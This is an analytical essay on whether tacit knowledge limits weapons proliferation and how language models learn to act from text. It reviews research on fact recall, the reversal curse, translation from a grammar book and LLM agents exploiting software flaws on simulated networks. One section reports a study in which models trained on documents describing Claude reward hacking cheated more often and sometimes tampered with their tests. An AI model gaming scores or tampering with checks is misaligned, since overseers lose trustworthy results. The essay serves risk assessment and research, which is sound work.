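Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that no single expert could have supplied everything that was missing. In her view, a team that works together for years develops knowledge that no member has in full, and most of it is lost when the team breaks up. This knowledge would be hard to rebuild in a covert programme, because such programmes usually start with little relevant expertise and their measures to avoid detection make it harder for people to learn from one another.

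The Soviet case is good evidence that protocols and samples were not enough for the factory to start production quickly. It is less clear how much of the delay came from missing tacit knowledge, because a new factory might have needed years of adjustment even if the original team had run it from the start. Stepnogorsk did eventually produce the weapon, with help that a terrorist group would be unlikely to get.

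The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed to develop biological weapons but made the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) quotes a study of the cult which suggests that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, and that chemists may be able to work from documents. The cult's record fits this explanation, but the difference could have had other causes, such as the people and materials it had for each project. The paper also notes that other scholars find tacit knowledge throughout science, and Collins has found it even in the use of bread machines, which come with a manual.

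MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, claim that designing nuclear weapons depends on knowledge that exists in people rather than on paper. They argue that if the present designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original process of invention.

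The two summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, the spy in Polanyi's example, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States would test the following month. Soviet designers, who included some of the best physicists in Europe, set out to copy it. Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

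Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so the four years don't measure the delay caused by a lack of tacit knowledge. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and could bring home more than documents, but Britain also took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly different design. This suggests to me that industry and organisation accounted for much of the delay in both countries.

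A defender of MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that the British scientists had brought back only their own share of what the American team knew.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers had access to everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down, but their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. However, they were deliberately trying new designs and materials, so the failures are weak evidence of how well they could have copied an existing design.

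Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. The people who built the first atomic bomb had never built one either, but they had a great deal of experience in related fields and acquired the rest as they went along. Anyone who tries now also has the advantage of knowing that it can be done. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves say their research doesn't rule out that people willing to take short cuts could put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

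### People who managed without a teacher

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a country without nuclear weapons could get using public information. It asked a few physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently considered credible.

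This is strong evidence that some people can design a basic nuclear weapon without learning from someone who has done it. It is much weaker evidence about building one, because the physicists never had to produce nuclear material, machine parts or make a device. When they wanted to run a test, they described it to experienced weapons designers, who told them what the result would have been. A real programme would have to run its own tests and might misread them. Design is also unusually suited to learning from text, since a trained physicist can do and check much of the work on paper.

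In 2011, a Norwegian extremist working alone and largely from the internet built a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey have since used the case to argue that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people suppose. His success shows that documents can be enough for one person to make a deadly weapon, but not how often they are enough, because people who try and fail attract much less attention. Like Aum's sarin, his bomb involved chemistry rather than living organisms, so it is weak evidence of whether someone could do the same in biology.

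He also had access to much more information than the laser builders of the 1970s could find in a journal. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who have written about biological weapons, argue that information technology erodes some tacit knowledge. For example, a video can show roughly how much grease to leave on a crystal, and someone on a forum can answer a question that a paper's author never thought of.

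Officials have made similar claims. Marris and colleagues quote a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, which suggested that online communities help people pass on tacit knowledge and that kits let less skilled people do work that used to require expertise. They think policy analysts who write like this have changed the meaning of "tacit knowledge". The background paper's claim about online communities seems right for knowledge that experts could describe but usually don't. It seems much less likely for physical skills that take practice, which people in Kardas and O'Brien's experiments did not gain from watching videos.

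Equipment can sometimes make a skill unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a common way of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and their staff only have to learn how to use it. Some synthetic biologists hope to make much more of biology this routine. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have made similar predictions about each new technology since the 1980s, and that the people making them tend to consider one stage of a weapon's development at a time. A machine that makes one stage easy may not help with the other stages or with combining them.

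### Chains of steps

Arguments about how hard a project is often depend on it having many steps. Suppose there are seven steps and each works half the time. If the steps are independent, the probability that all seven work the first time is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, which makes failure look almost certain.

But people rarely give up after one failure. If they can try each step up to five times, they get through any given step with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and through all seven with a probability of about 80%. In general, for n steps, a probability p of success on each try and up to k tries at each step, the probability of finishing is

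P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]ⁿ.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for a real project. They show that the number of steps means little until we know how often people can repeat each one. The higher figure also depends on several assumptions.

It assumes that people notice when a step has failed. If they can tell only at the end, they have to repeat the whole chain each time. Five complete attempts then give them about a 4% chance of succeeding, and they would need more than 200 to reach 80%. In the cancer project, the teams knew something was wrong before they started treatment because the glow was missing. The Glasgow physicists had no such signal, because a poor result could come from either a bad crystal or a bad measurement. A document can help by describing what success looks like at each stage, as well as by making success more likely.

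The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same chance of success. This assumption can fail, as it did in Glasgow. Between the Russian physicist's visits, the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending a piece of sapphire he had left with them, and never got a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. Collins reports that when the group wrote to the physicist, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them, so more tries with it would not have helped.

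Suppose each step in the example has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that repetition cannot fix, and that without such a fault each try succeeds 62.5% of the time. The first try at a step still works half the time, so the chance of getting through all seven steps at the first attempt is still 0.8%. But with five tries at each step, the chance of finishing falls from 80% to about 20%.

People can also do better than the formula suggests, because they learn from failure. The team whose mice did not glow changed the cells and the schedule rather than repeating the same procedure. An expert is more likely than a novice to know what to change, and can sometimes recognise that changing the method won't help.

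The steps may also depend on each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the American and Soviet biological programmes both had contamination problems they sometimes could not overcome, and that an agent could fail partway through the process. A mistake at a late step may destroy what the earlier steps produced, so that people have to start again.

Finally, repetition takes materials and time. In the example, people need an average of about two tries per step, or about 14 in all, which is manageable if each takes an afternoon. But in the cancer project, laboratory work on each paper took an average of 90 weeks, and the teams abandoned some experiments because further attempts would have cost too much. A secret programme also has to stay hidden while it keeps trying. Dennis therefore thinks that although a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a determined state, it matters to governments because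 each delay gives them more time to find the programme and respond.

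## How does a language model turn what it reads into something it can do?

The physicists in Glasgow could reopen the Moscow group's book whenever a measurement went wrong. A language model can similarly refer back to a document in its context, but not to one that appeared only in its pretraining data. Training on that document leaves only a small change in the model's parameters, which may not be enough for the model to answer a question about the document, let alone follow its instructions.

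### What "one-shot" means

In machine learning, learning a task "in one shot" usually means being given one worked example in the prompt. Someone might show a model that "hot" becomes "cold", then give it "early" and get "late". The model had already learned about opposites from many examples in pretraining, and the one in the prompt only indicated which ability to use. The example doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has no effect on later conversations.

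Programmers also say that a model "one-shotted" a program if the program worked on the first attempt, however much training the model had. Neither meaning implies that a model can read a document once in training and use it from then on. Whether a model can do that matters more for proposals to restrict training text, because if it could, a single overlooked page might teach it a dangerous procedure.

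A harmless example shows why the claim is doubtful. Suppose a note says that Marta Quill was born in Lyon, trained in Geneva and bakes her soufflé on the lowest shelf. If a user pastes the note into a conversation, almost any recent model will correctly answer both which shelf she uses and who bakes on the lowest shelf, because the whole note is in the conversation.

Now suppose that a developer puts the note into a pretraining collection once. When the training algorithm reaches "lowest", it adjusts the parameters to raise

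p(lowest | Marta Quill, born in Lyon, trained in Geneva, bakes her soufflé on the …).

But a user who asks about the shelf needs the model to give a high value to

p(lowest | Which shelf does Marta Quill use?).

Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so raising one may raise the other, but training doesn't require it. The adjustment is also small, and the algorithm then makes a huge number of others for unrelated text.

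### How many exposures a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested when a model can use a fact it has stored. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models on these biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

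With one biography per person, a model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Even a larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times still failed. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, the score rose to 96.6%. It was 41% when the five differed only in wording and 70% when they differed only in sentence order.

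Allen-Zhu and Li explained this by testing which facts they could predict from a model's internal state at each point in a biography. With one version per person, they could not predict the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned something like "a person with this birthday who went to this university works for this company", which is useless when a question gives only the name. With five shuffled versions, they could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared.

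Models also got better at answering questions about people with only one biography when other people in the collection had many. Mixing questions and answers into the first stage of training, rather than leaving them for fine-tuning, raised the score with single biographies to 86.6%. So a model can sometimes use a fact it has met in only one version. A rare document may be easier to learn from if the collection covers similar subjects well.

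Real training collections are much messier. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in several collections that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, an average gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. The counts are rough, because only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked contained useful information.

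People who could read the relevant passages did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference.

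Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. The estimate extrapolates from 2022 models and assumes that little changes except size, so it is a poor guide to current systems. But the problem seems to persist in later models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews later work and concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail persistently on rare and specialised knowledge. Letting a model look up documents helps more directly. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model needed much less relevant pretraining text when the search succeeded.

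### Acting on a description

Doing what a document describes takes much more than answering a question about it. Researchers study part of this difference in work on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that are not in the prompt.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training text contained no examples of its answers. The researchers then asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather. To succeed, a model had to produce German, not just report that Pangolin speaks it.

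GPT-3, the largest model they tested, scored at most 6% across the seven tasks after training on 300 identical copies of each description. An untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. GPT-3 scored 17% after training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead. The best score was 9% when the question named only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two documents.

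Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, while larger ones were better at behaving that way. This resembles Ryle's chess player, who could recite the maxims but played badly, although the gap between reciting and doing narrowed as models grew. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

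The tasks also required no new skill. GPT-3 had learned German in pretraining, and it learned from the description only when to use it. People in the fear studies likewise learned from a sentence when to press a key that they could already press. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that novel tasks would be a harder test.

A description can also affect later practice. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write film reviews. Positive reviews earned up to one point, and any reply in German earned ten more, but the prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model that had read about Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time. A model that had read the same documents except those about Pangolin never discovered the bonus. The description helped in the same way as advice had helped the video game players, by suggesting something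 worth trying.

Training text often contains contradictory descriptions, so Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when two news sources disagree about a chatbot. When one source had been right about other chatbots three quarters of the time, the model gave that source's version in 92% of new cases. The model only had to recall the description, though, and early attempts to get models to act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

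### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model often cannot reverse a fact from its training in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and description in the same order.

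When the description came before the name in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description from the name 50% of the time. In both cases, its accuracy in the reverse direction was about zero. When it had been trained with the name first and was then given only the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

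The rule that the computer player used to interpret advice would connect the two directions:

p(name | description) ∝ p(description | name) × p(name).

When a text gives a name before its description, ordinary training raises the probability the model assigns to the description given the name. Training includes no step that works out the probability of the name given the description, so a model may never learn it unless some text puts the description first.

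The order of the text also matters when models learn from instructions. Berglund and colleagues trained models on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer", and the models followed more than 80% of them correctly. They followed less than 7% correctly when the form was "give this answer when you see this question". A manual that lists each remedy before the fault it cures might therefore be poor training material for a model that will be asked about faults.

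The researchers looked for the same effect in facts about real people. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private people.

The curse is a limit of a common way of training, not of language models in general. *The Reversal Curse* reports that models have no difficulty when the fact is in context. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared two families of models with different training objectives. On one version of the test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that training on text in both directions helps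 considerably. They also argue that even trillions of tokens of text will not remove the problem on their own, because most facts appear too rarely to turn up in both orders.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Removing explicit statements of a dangerous fact from the training text would be a strong safeguard if models had trouble with every fact not stated there in a convenient form. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a missing fact from hints scattered across many documents.

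Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between a known city and a place called "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No statement gave City 50337's location, but together they implied that it was Paris. Afterwards, with no distances in its context, the model named the hidden city 56% of the time, averaged over five cities. It could also often pick out a typical local food, which required it to combine the inferred location with what it had already learned about the world.

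Models did something similar with arithmetic. After seeing only inputs and outputs of a function labelled with a random string of letters, GPT-3.5 could often write down its definition, such as "add 14". It could also work backwards from an output to an input, though it had seen no examples of this for that function. The researchers suggest the reversal curse did not apply because the model already knew how to invert simple functions and the relationship between inputs and outputs was not arbitrary.

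These are real inferences, but they took a lot of evidence. The model saw about 5,000 distances for each city, all in a consistent format and labelled as concerning the same place. The model did poorly when the researchers mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability may grow with scale. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the ability unlikely to appear in contexts that matter for safety, since these would need much more complex reasoning. They were judging models that developers have since far surpassed, so their judgement would need new experiments to support it now.

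The kind of missing fact probably matters as well. A city's location determines its distance from every other place, so thousands of those distances leave almost no doubt about where it is. But the published methods in cancer biology left out how many cells to inject into each mouse, and other papers might not determine that number. If they don't, a model cannot infer it from them, however good it is at combining hints.

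### Documents about cheating

A description can also affect what a model tends to do. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by gaming the scoring instead of doing what the person wanted, as when a student pads an essay to please a marker who counts words. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether reading about this behaviour makes a model do it more.

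Researchers had a model write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often games its scoring and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed the subject in similar vocabulary, and neither contained an example of the behaviour. The researchers then trained several models further on one set or the other and gave them office tasks with some temptation to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

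In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude cheats. Training on documents that said the opposite instead lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One of the other models did not cheat more after the first set, and the researchers could not explain why.

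The two sets used similar words, so the difference is good evidence that models responded to what the documents claimed. Some of the effect also carried over to a different kind of task, programming. After reading the first set, Haiku tried in 0.09% of cases to tamper with the test that marked its answers, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set.

But these models could already exaggerate the merits of a phone. The experiment shows that text can change how often a model does something it is already able to do. It gives no evidence that reading about a procedure teaches a model to carry it out. If anything, the extra training made the models slightly worse at programming.

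The amount of text was also unrealistic. The documents about cheating totaled about 150 million tokens, perhaps a thousand books' worth, and the models read them three times at the end of pretraining. After Hu and colleagues gave Haiku more realistic training as a helpful assistant, the tampering disappeared or nearly did, and the other effects became much weaker. They describe the work as preliminary.

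Researchers have since found that the influence can also run in the other direction, from behaviour to description. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure computer code, and the model then described the code it wrote as insecure. Practitioners, like Polanyi's cyclist, often cannot describe what they do, but a model sometimes can without any training in describing it.

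### A language from one grammar book

The clearest test of whether a model can learn a substantial skill from one document uses Kalamang, a newly documented language that was absent from models' training text. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues put a 500-page grammar of Kalamang into models' context and asked them to translate. Models translated much better with the book than without it, which suggested that they could learn a language by reading about its rules, roughly as a linguist might.

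Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, suspected that the rules in a grammar book contribute little to a model's ability to translate. A grammar book also contains example sentences with translations. They separated these from the explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model. They scored the model's translations by how closely they matched reference translations, with 100 being a perfect match.

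| In the model's context | English into Kalamang | Kalamang into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples took up less than a fifth of the book but provided nearly all of its benefit. The model translated better with the explanations alone than with nothing, and adding them to the examples seemed to help slightly with translation into Kalamang. But Aycock and colleagues could explain the scores by how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the context. The explanations mention some Kalamang words too, so the model may have been using them as a poor dictionary.

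Gemini scored 38.9 translating into Kalamang when the researchers gave it a handful of sentences containing words similar to those it had to translate. This was better than its score with the whole book, and it took less than a hundredth of the text.

Translation may not be the best test of whether grammar helps, so the researchers also asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and to label the grammatical parts of words. The full explanations again helped little. However, the results improved slightly when they gave the model a standard-format list of the language's features, such as word order, along with the examples. The list was nearly as long as the explanations, so the model could apparently use some rules if they were in a suitable form. The original book may have been an unfair test, because its author wrote it for linguists rather than for people learning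 to speak Kalamang.

The results fit Ryle's view that people learn methods more from examples and exercises than from statements of rules. They don't establish that models in general learn this way, because Gemini 1.5 Flash was a cheap model even in 2024, and a newer one that reasons at length before answering might make better use of an explanation. Still, a document's value to a model may depend heavily on whether it contains worked examples, and a procedure without them could be much harder to learn from than its length suggests.

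### The same facts in parameters and in context

The experiments with chatbots, cities and grammar books used different material, so we can't use them to judge whether context is better than training for the same text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its context, then asked it questions that required some inference.

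On the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, the model was almost always right about reversed facts when it had the facts in context, and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. In another test, it was given statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. It again did better with the statements in context, though by a smaller margin. It also did much better with context when it had to combine two statements, such as "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp", to conclude that all troff are yomp.

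Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues invented a world of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for everything. After fine-tuning on articles about this world, the model could answer some reversed questions, perhaps because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. Putting the articles in context still worked better overall. But with either method, questions were hard when the model had only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

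These findings seem to conflict with those of Treutlein and colleagues, whose models identified hidden cities after fine-tuning on distances but failed when given the distances in context. But the tasks were quite different. Lampinen and colleagues tested conclusions that follow from one or two clear statements. Identifying a hidden city required combining many distances, and GPT-3.5 could fit at most 200 of them in its context and had no chance to reason step by step. Context seems better for using a few explicit statements, while training can extract a pattern from thousands of observations.

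Most of this evidence is about facts. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with an invented mathematical procedure, similar to taking a derivative, in which the model had to combine rules in ways it had not seen. The model again did better with the material in its context than after fine-tuning on it, especially when there were few examples. Such a procedure is closer to know-how than facts are, although a model can carry it out entirely by writing symbols.

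Developers can reduce the gap. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the training set. The fine-tuned model then often did as well as a model given the documents in context, and sometimes better. This fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with their five biographies. How much a model gains from training on a text therefore depends on how the developer prepares the text as well as on its content.

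A model with the right document in context may still use it improperly. *METER* (2026), a test of reasoning about cause and effect in supplied text, found that irrelevant passages easily distracted models and that on harder questions their answers often departed from the text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside models when they do this, and found that a model can internally represent the role of a piece of the context without this reliably affecting what it writes. An expert who compares the answer with the document may notice such a mistake, but a beginner who needed the model to explain the document probably won't.

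## Is reading enough where the work itself is done in text?

A beginner who follows a model's mistaken reading of a laboratory manual may not discover the mistake until an experiment fails weeks later. If the manual is for software, he often discovers it within seconds, because the program stops and prints an error message.

Software and computer security are probably the easiest fields in which to get from reading to doing. People do this work by typing programs and commands, so a model that can write can already take every action the work requires. A software manual can print the exact command, while a recipe has to rely on the cook's skill at folding egg whites. The computer's output is usually text too, so a model can read it in its context and try something else. A failed attempt matters little if people can restore a saved copy of the system and start again. Under these conditions,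 repeated tries most improve the chance of completing a long series of steps.

Programmers leave better written records than cooks or biologists. A program is itself a written account of what the computer has to do. People also post faulty programs online with the error messages and corrections, so training text contains records of practice as well as instructions. Much still goes unwritten, such as why an experienced security tester spends a day on one odd server reply and ignores fifty others.

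### Descriptions of known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a written description helps a model break into software. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the owner of a particular system has not yet fixed. The researchers collected 15 of these and rebuilt the affected software on isolated machines. They gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal and a few other tools, along with the published description of each flaw. Such descriptions often explain what is wrong without giving the steps to exploit it.

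GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it had the descriptions and only one (7%) when it did not, counting a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked. With descriptions, 40% of single tries succeeded. If each try had an independent 40% chance, at least one of five would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so repetition is enough to explain why the five-try rate is higher than the single-try rate.

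GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it was not just recalling what it had read about them in training. But the agent could also search the web, and a description makes it much easier to know what to search for, so some of the benefit of the description may have come from other documents, perhaps including worked examples.

The descriptions may also have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without them, it correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one of those. It may have used up its effort on wrong guesses. It took about 21 actions on average without a description, when it had much more to find out, and 24 with one. Fang and colleagues suspect that its limited context length was partly responsible.

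The researchers gave the same descriptions to nine other models, including GPT-3.5, and none exploited a single flaw. These models appeared to be much worse at using the tools. This fits Pavese's account of practical knowledge, in which instructions help only a reader who can already carry out the steps that the instructions don't break down further.

The ratio between the two conditions is very uncertain because the comparison group had only one success, and a second would have halved the ratio. *CVE-Bench* (2025) later tested agents built mainly on GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, on another set of real flaws. The agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without descriptions and up to 25% with them. The two experiments don't conflict, since they used different flaws and agents, but the later one suggests that a description does not always help as much as it did in 2024. Both results are now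 out of date as measures of what models can do.

### Simulated attacks from beginning to end

An attack on a company usually requires exploiting more than one flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

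In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newest results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026.

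| Model | Range | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
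| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Small improvements at each step can produce large changes in this table. Suppose the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, which they surely are not. A model that gets through each step with probability p would then finish with probability p³². It would need a p of about 96.3% to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. So cutting the failure rate at each step from about 4% to under 2% could double the completion rate.

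Longer attempts help as well. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's first two ranges and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing spent on an attempt:

steps completed ≈ a + b log₁₀(C),

where C is the amount of computing and a and b depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore added about the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no point at which this stopped.

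The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-run company would be. Its builders planted the flaws, nobody defends it, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has stronger protections and no deliberately planted route. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones by the summer, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but never solved Zero Energy. AISI spent five months preparing the new range, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute admitting that a model solved it the first time the range was used.

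The test had weaknesses that favoured the models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make models decline such work, and no security team was watching the network. AISI still considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner might improve them.

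### Practice inside a computer

These scores show what the models can do, but not how much of it they owe to reading. Developers also let leading models practise, through reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the model writes an attempt y at a task x, a test gives the attempt a score R, and the algorithm changes the parameters to increase

(R − b) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where b is the average score of attempts at that task. If an attempt beats the average, the model becomes more likely to write something like it again, and if it does worse, less likely. Pretraining also raises the probability of text, but that text is what somebody else wrote. Here the model is learning from its own attempts, which is much closer to a typist's practice than to studying a chart of the keyboard.

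Reading still matters because it can give a model the first successes that practice builds on. If every attempt scores zero, R − b is also zero and the model learns nothing. A model that has read many programs will occasionally write one that passes the test, and reinforcement learning can then make such successes common. Similarly, in the film review experiment, only the model that had read about Pangolin found the bonus for German replies.

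In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, both leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that practice of this kind will soon matter far more than human text. They say that models first learned to use software tools largely from human examples, but that their coding ability increasingly depends on running code and seeing what happens. They also cite AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs.

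In their view, a model that only imitates people cannot go far beyond what people already know, because nobody has written down the discoveries that remain to be made. This seems right about imitation in the narrow sense, but a model may also combine written facts in new ways, as the model that located the hidden city did. The essay is a forecast by two advocates of learning by practice, and it doesn't measure how much reading and practice each contribute. They acknowledge that earlier systems that learned by practice mastered games such as chess and Go but did not handle open-ended problems. They also acknowledge that training on human text gave models their breadth.

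Computer security is well suited to this kind of practice. A developer can check automatically whether an attack on a simulated network worked, and can run thousands of copies of the network at once. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a model that succeeds on a simulated network has practised on something similar. GPT-4 appeared in 2023 and probably had much less practice at running code than current models, so its results with flaw descriptions may be better evidence of what a model can learn by reading. But OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's training to settle this.

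Scores on older and newer software flaws hint at how much familiarity matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, says the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have read about the older flaws in training or practised on them, or the newer ones may be harder. If the figures are right, the 100% overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar flaws, though 39% is still far from zero.

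### A test of reading alone

Researchers could separate the effects of reading from those of practice by inventing software that no model has seen. Its commands would have meaningless names and behave in ways nobody could guess, and an accurate manual would explain them. They would then give a model the same set of tasks under four conditions.

| | One attempt, no feedback | Many attempts, with the tool's replies |
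|---|---|---|
| No manual | Guessing | Practice alone |
| Manual in context | Reading alone | Reading and practice |

The difference between reading alone and guessing would measure what the manual contributes. The jobs should differ from any worked examples in the manual so that the model can't copy them. Repeating the test without the examples would also help, because examples provided nearly all the benefit of the Kalamang grammar book.

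This design still would not show what a model could do if it had only read. A model may succeed with a new manual on its first attempt because it has practised with thousands of other tools. Researchers would have to run the same test on a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. They would also have to train another copy on text that includes the manual to learn anything about restrictions on training text.

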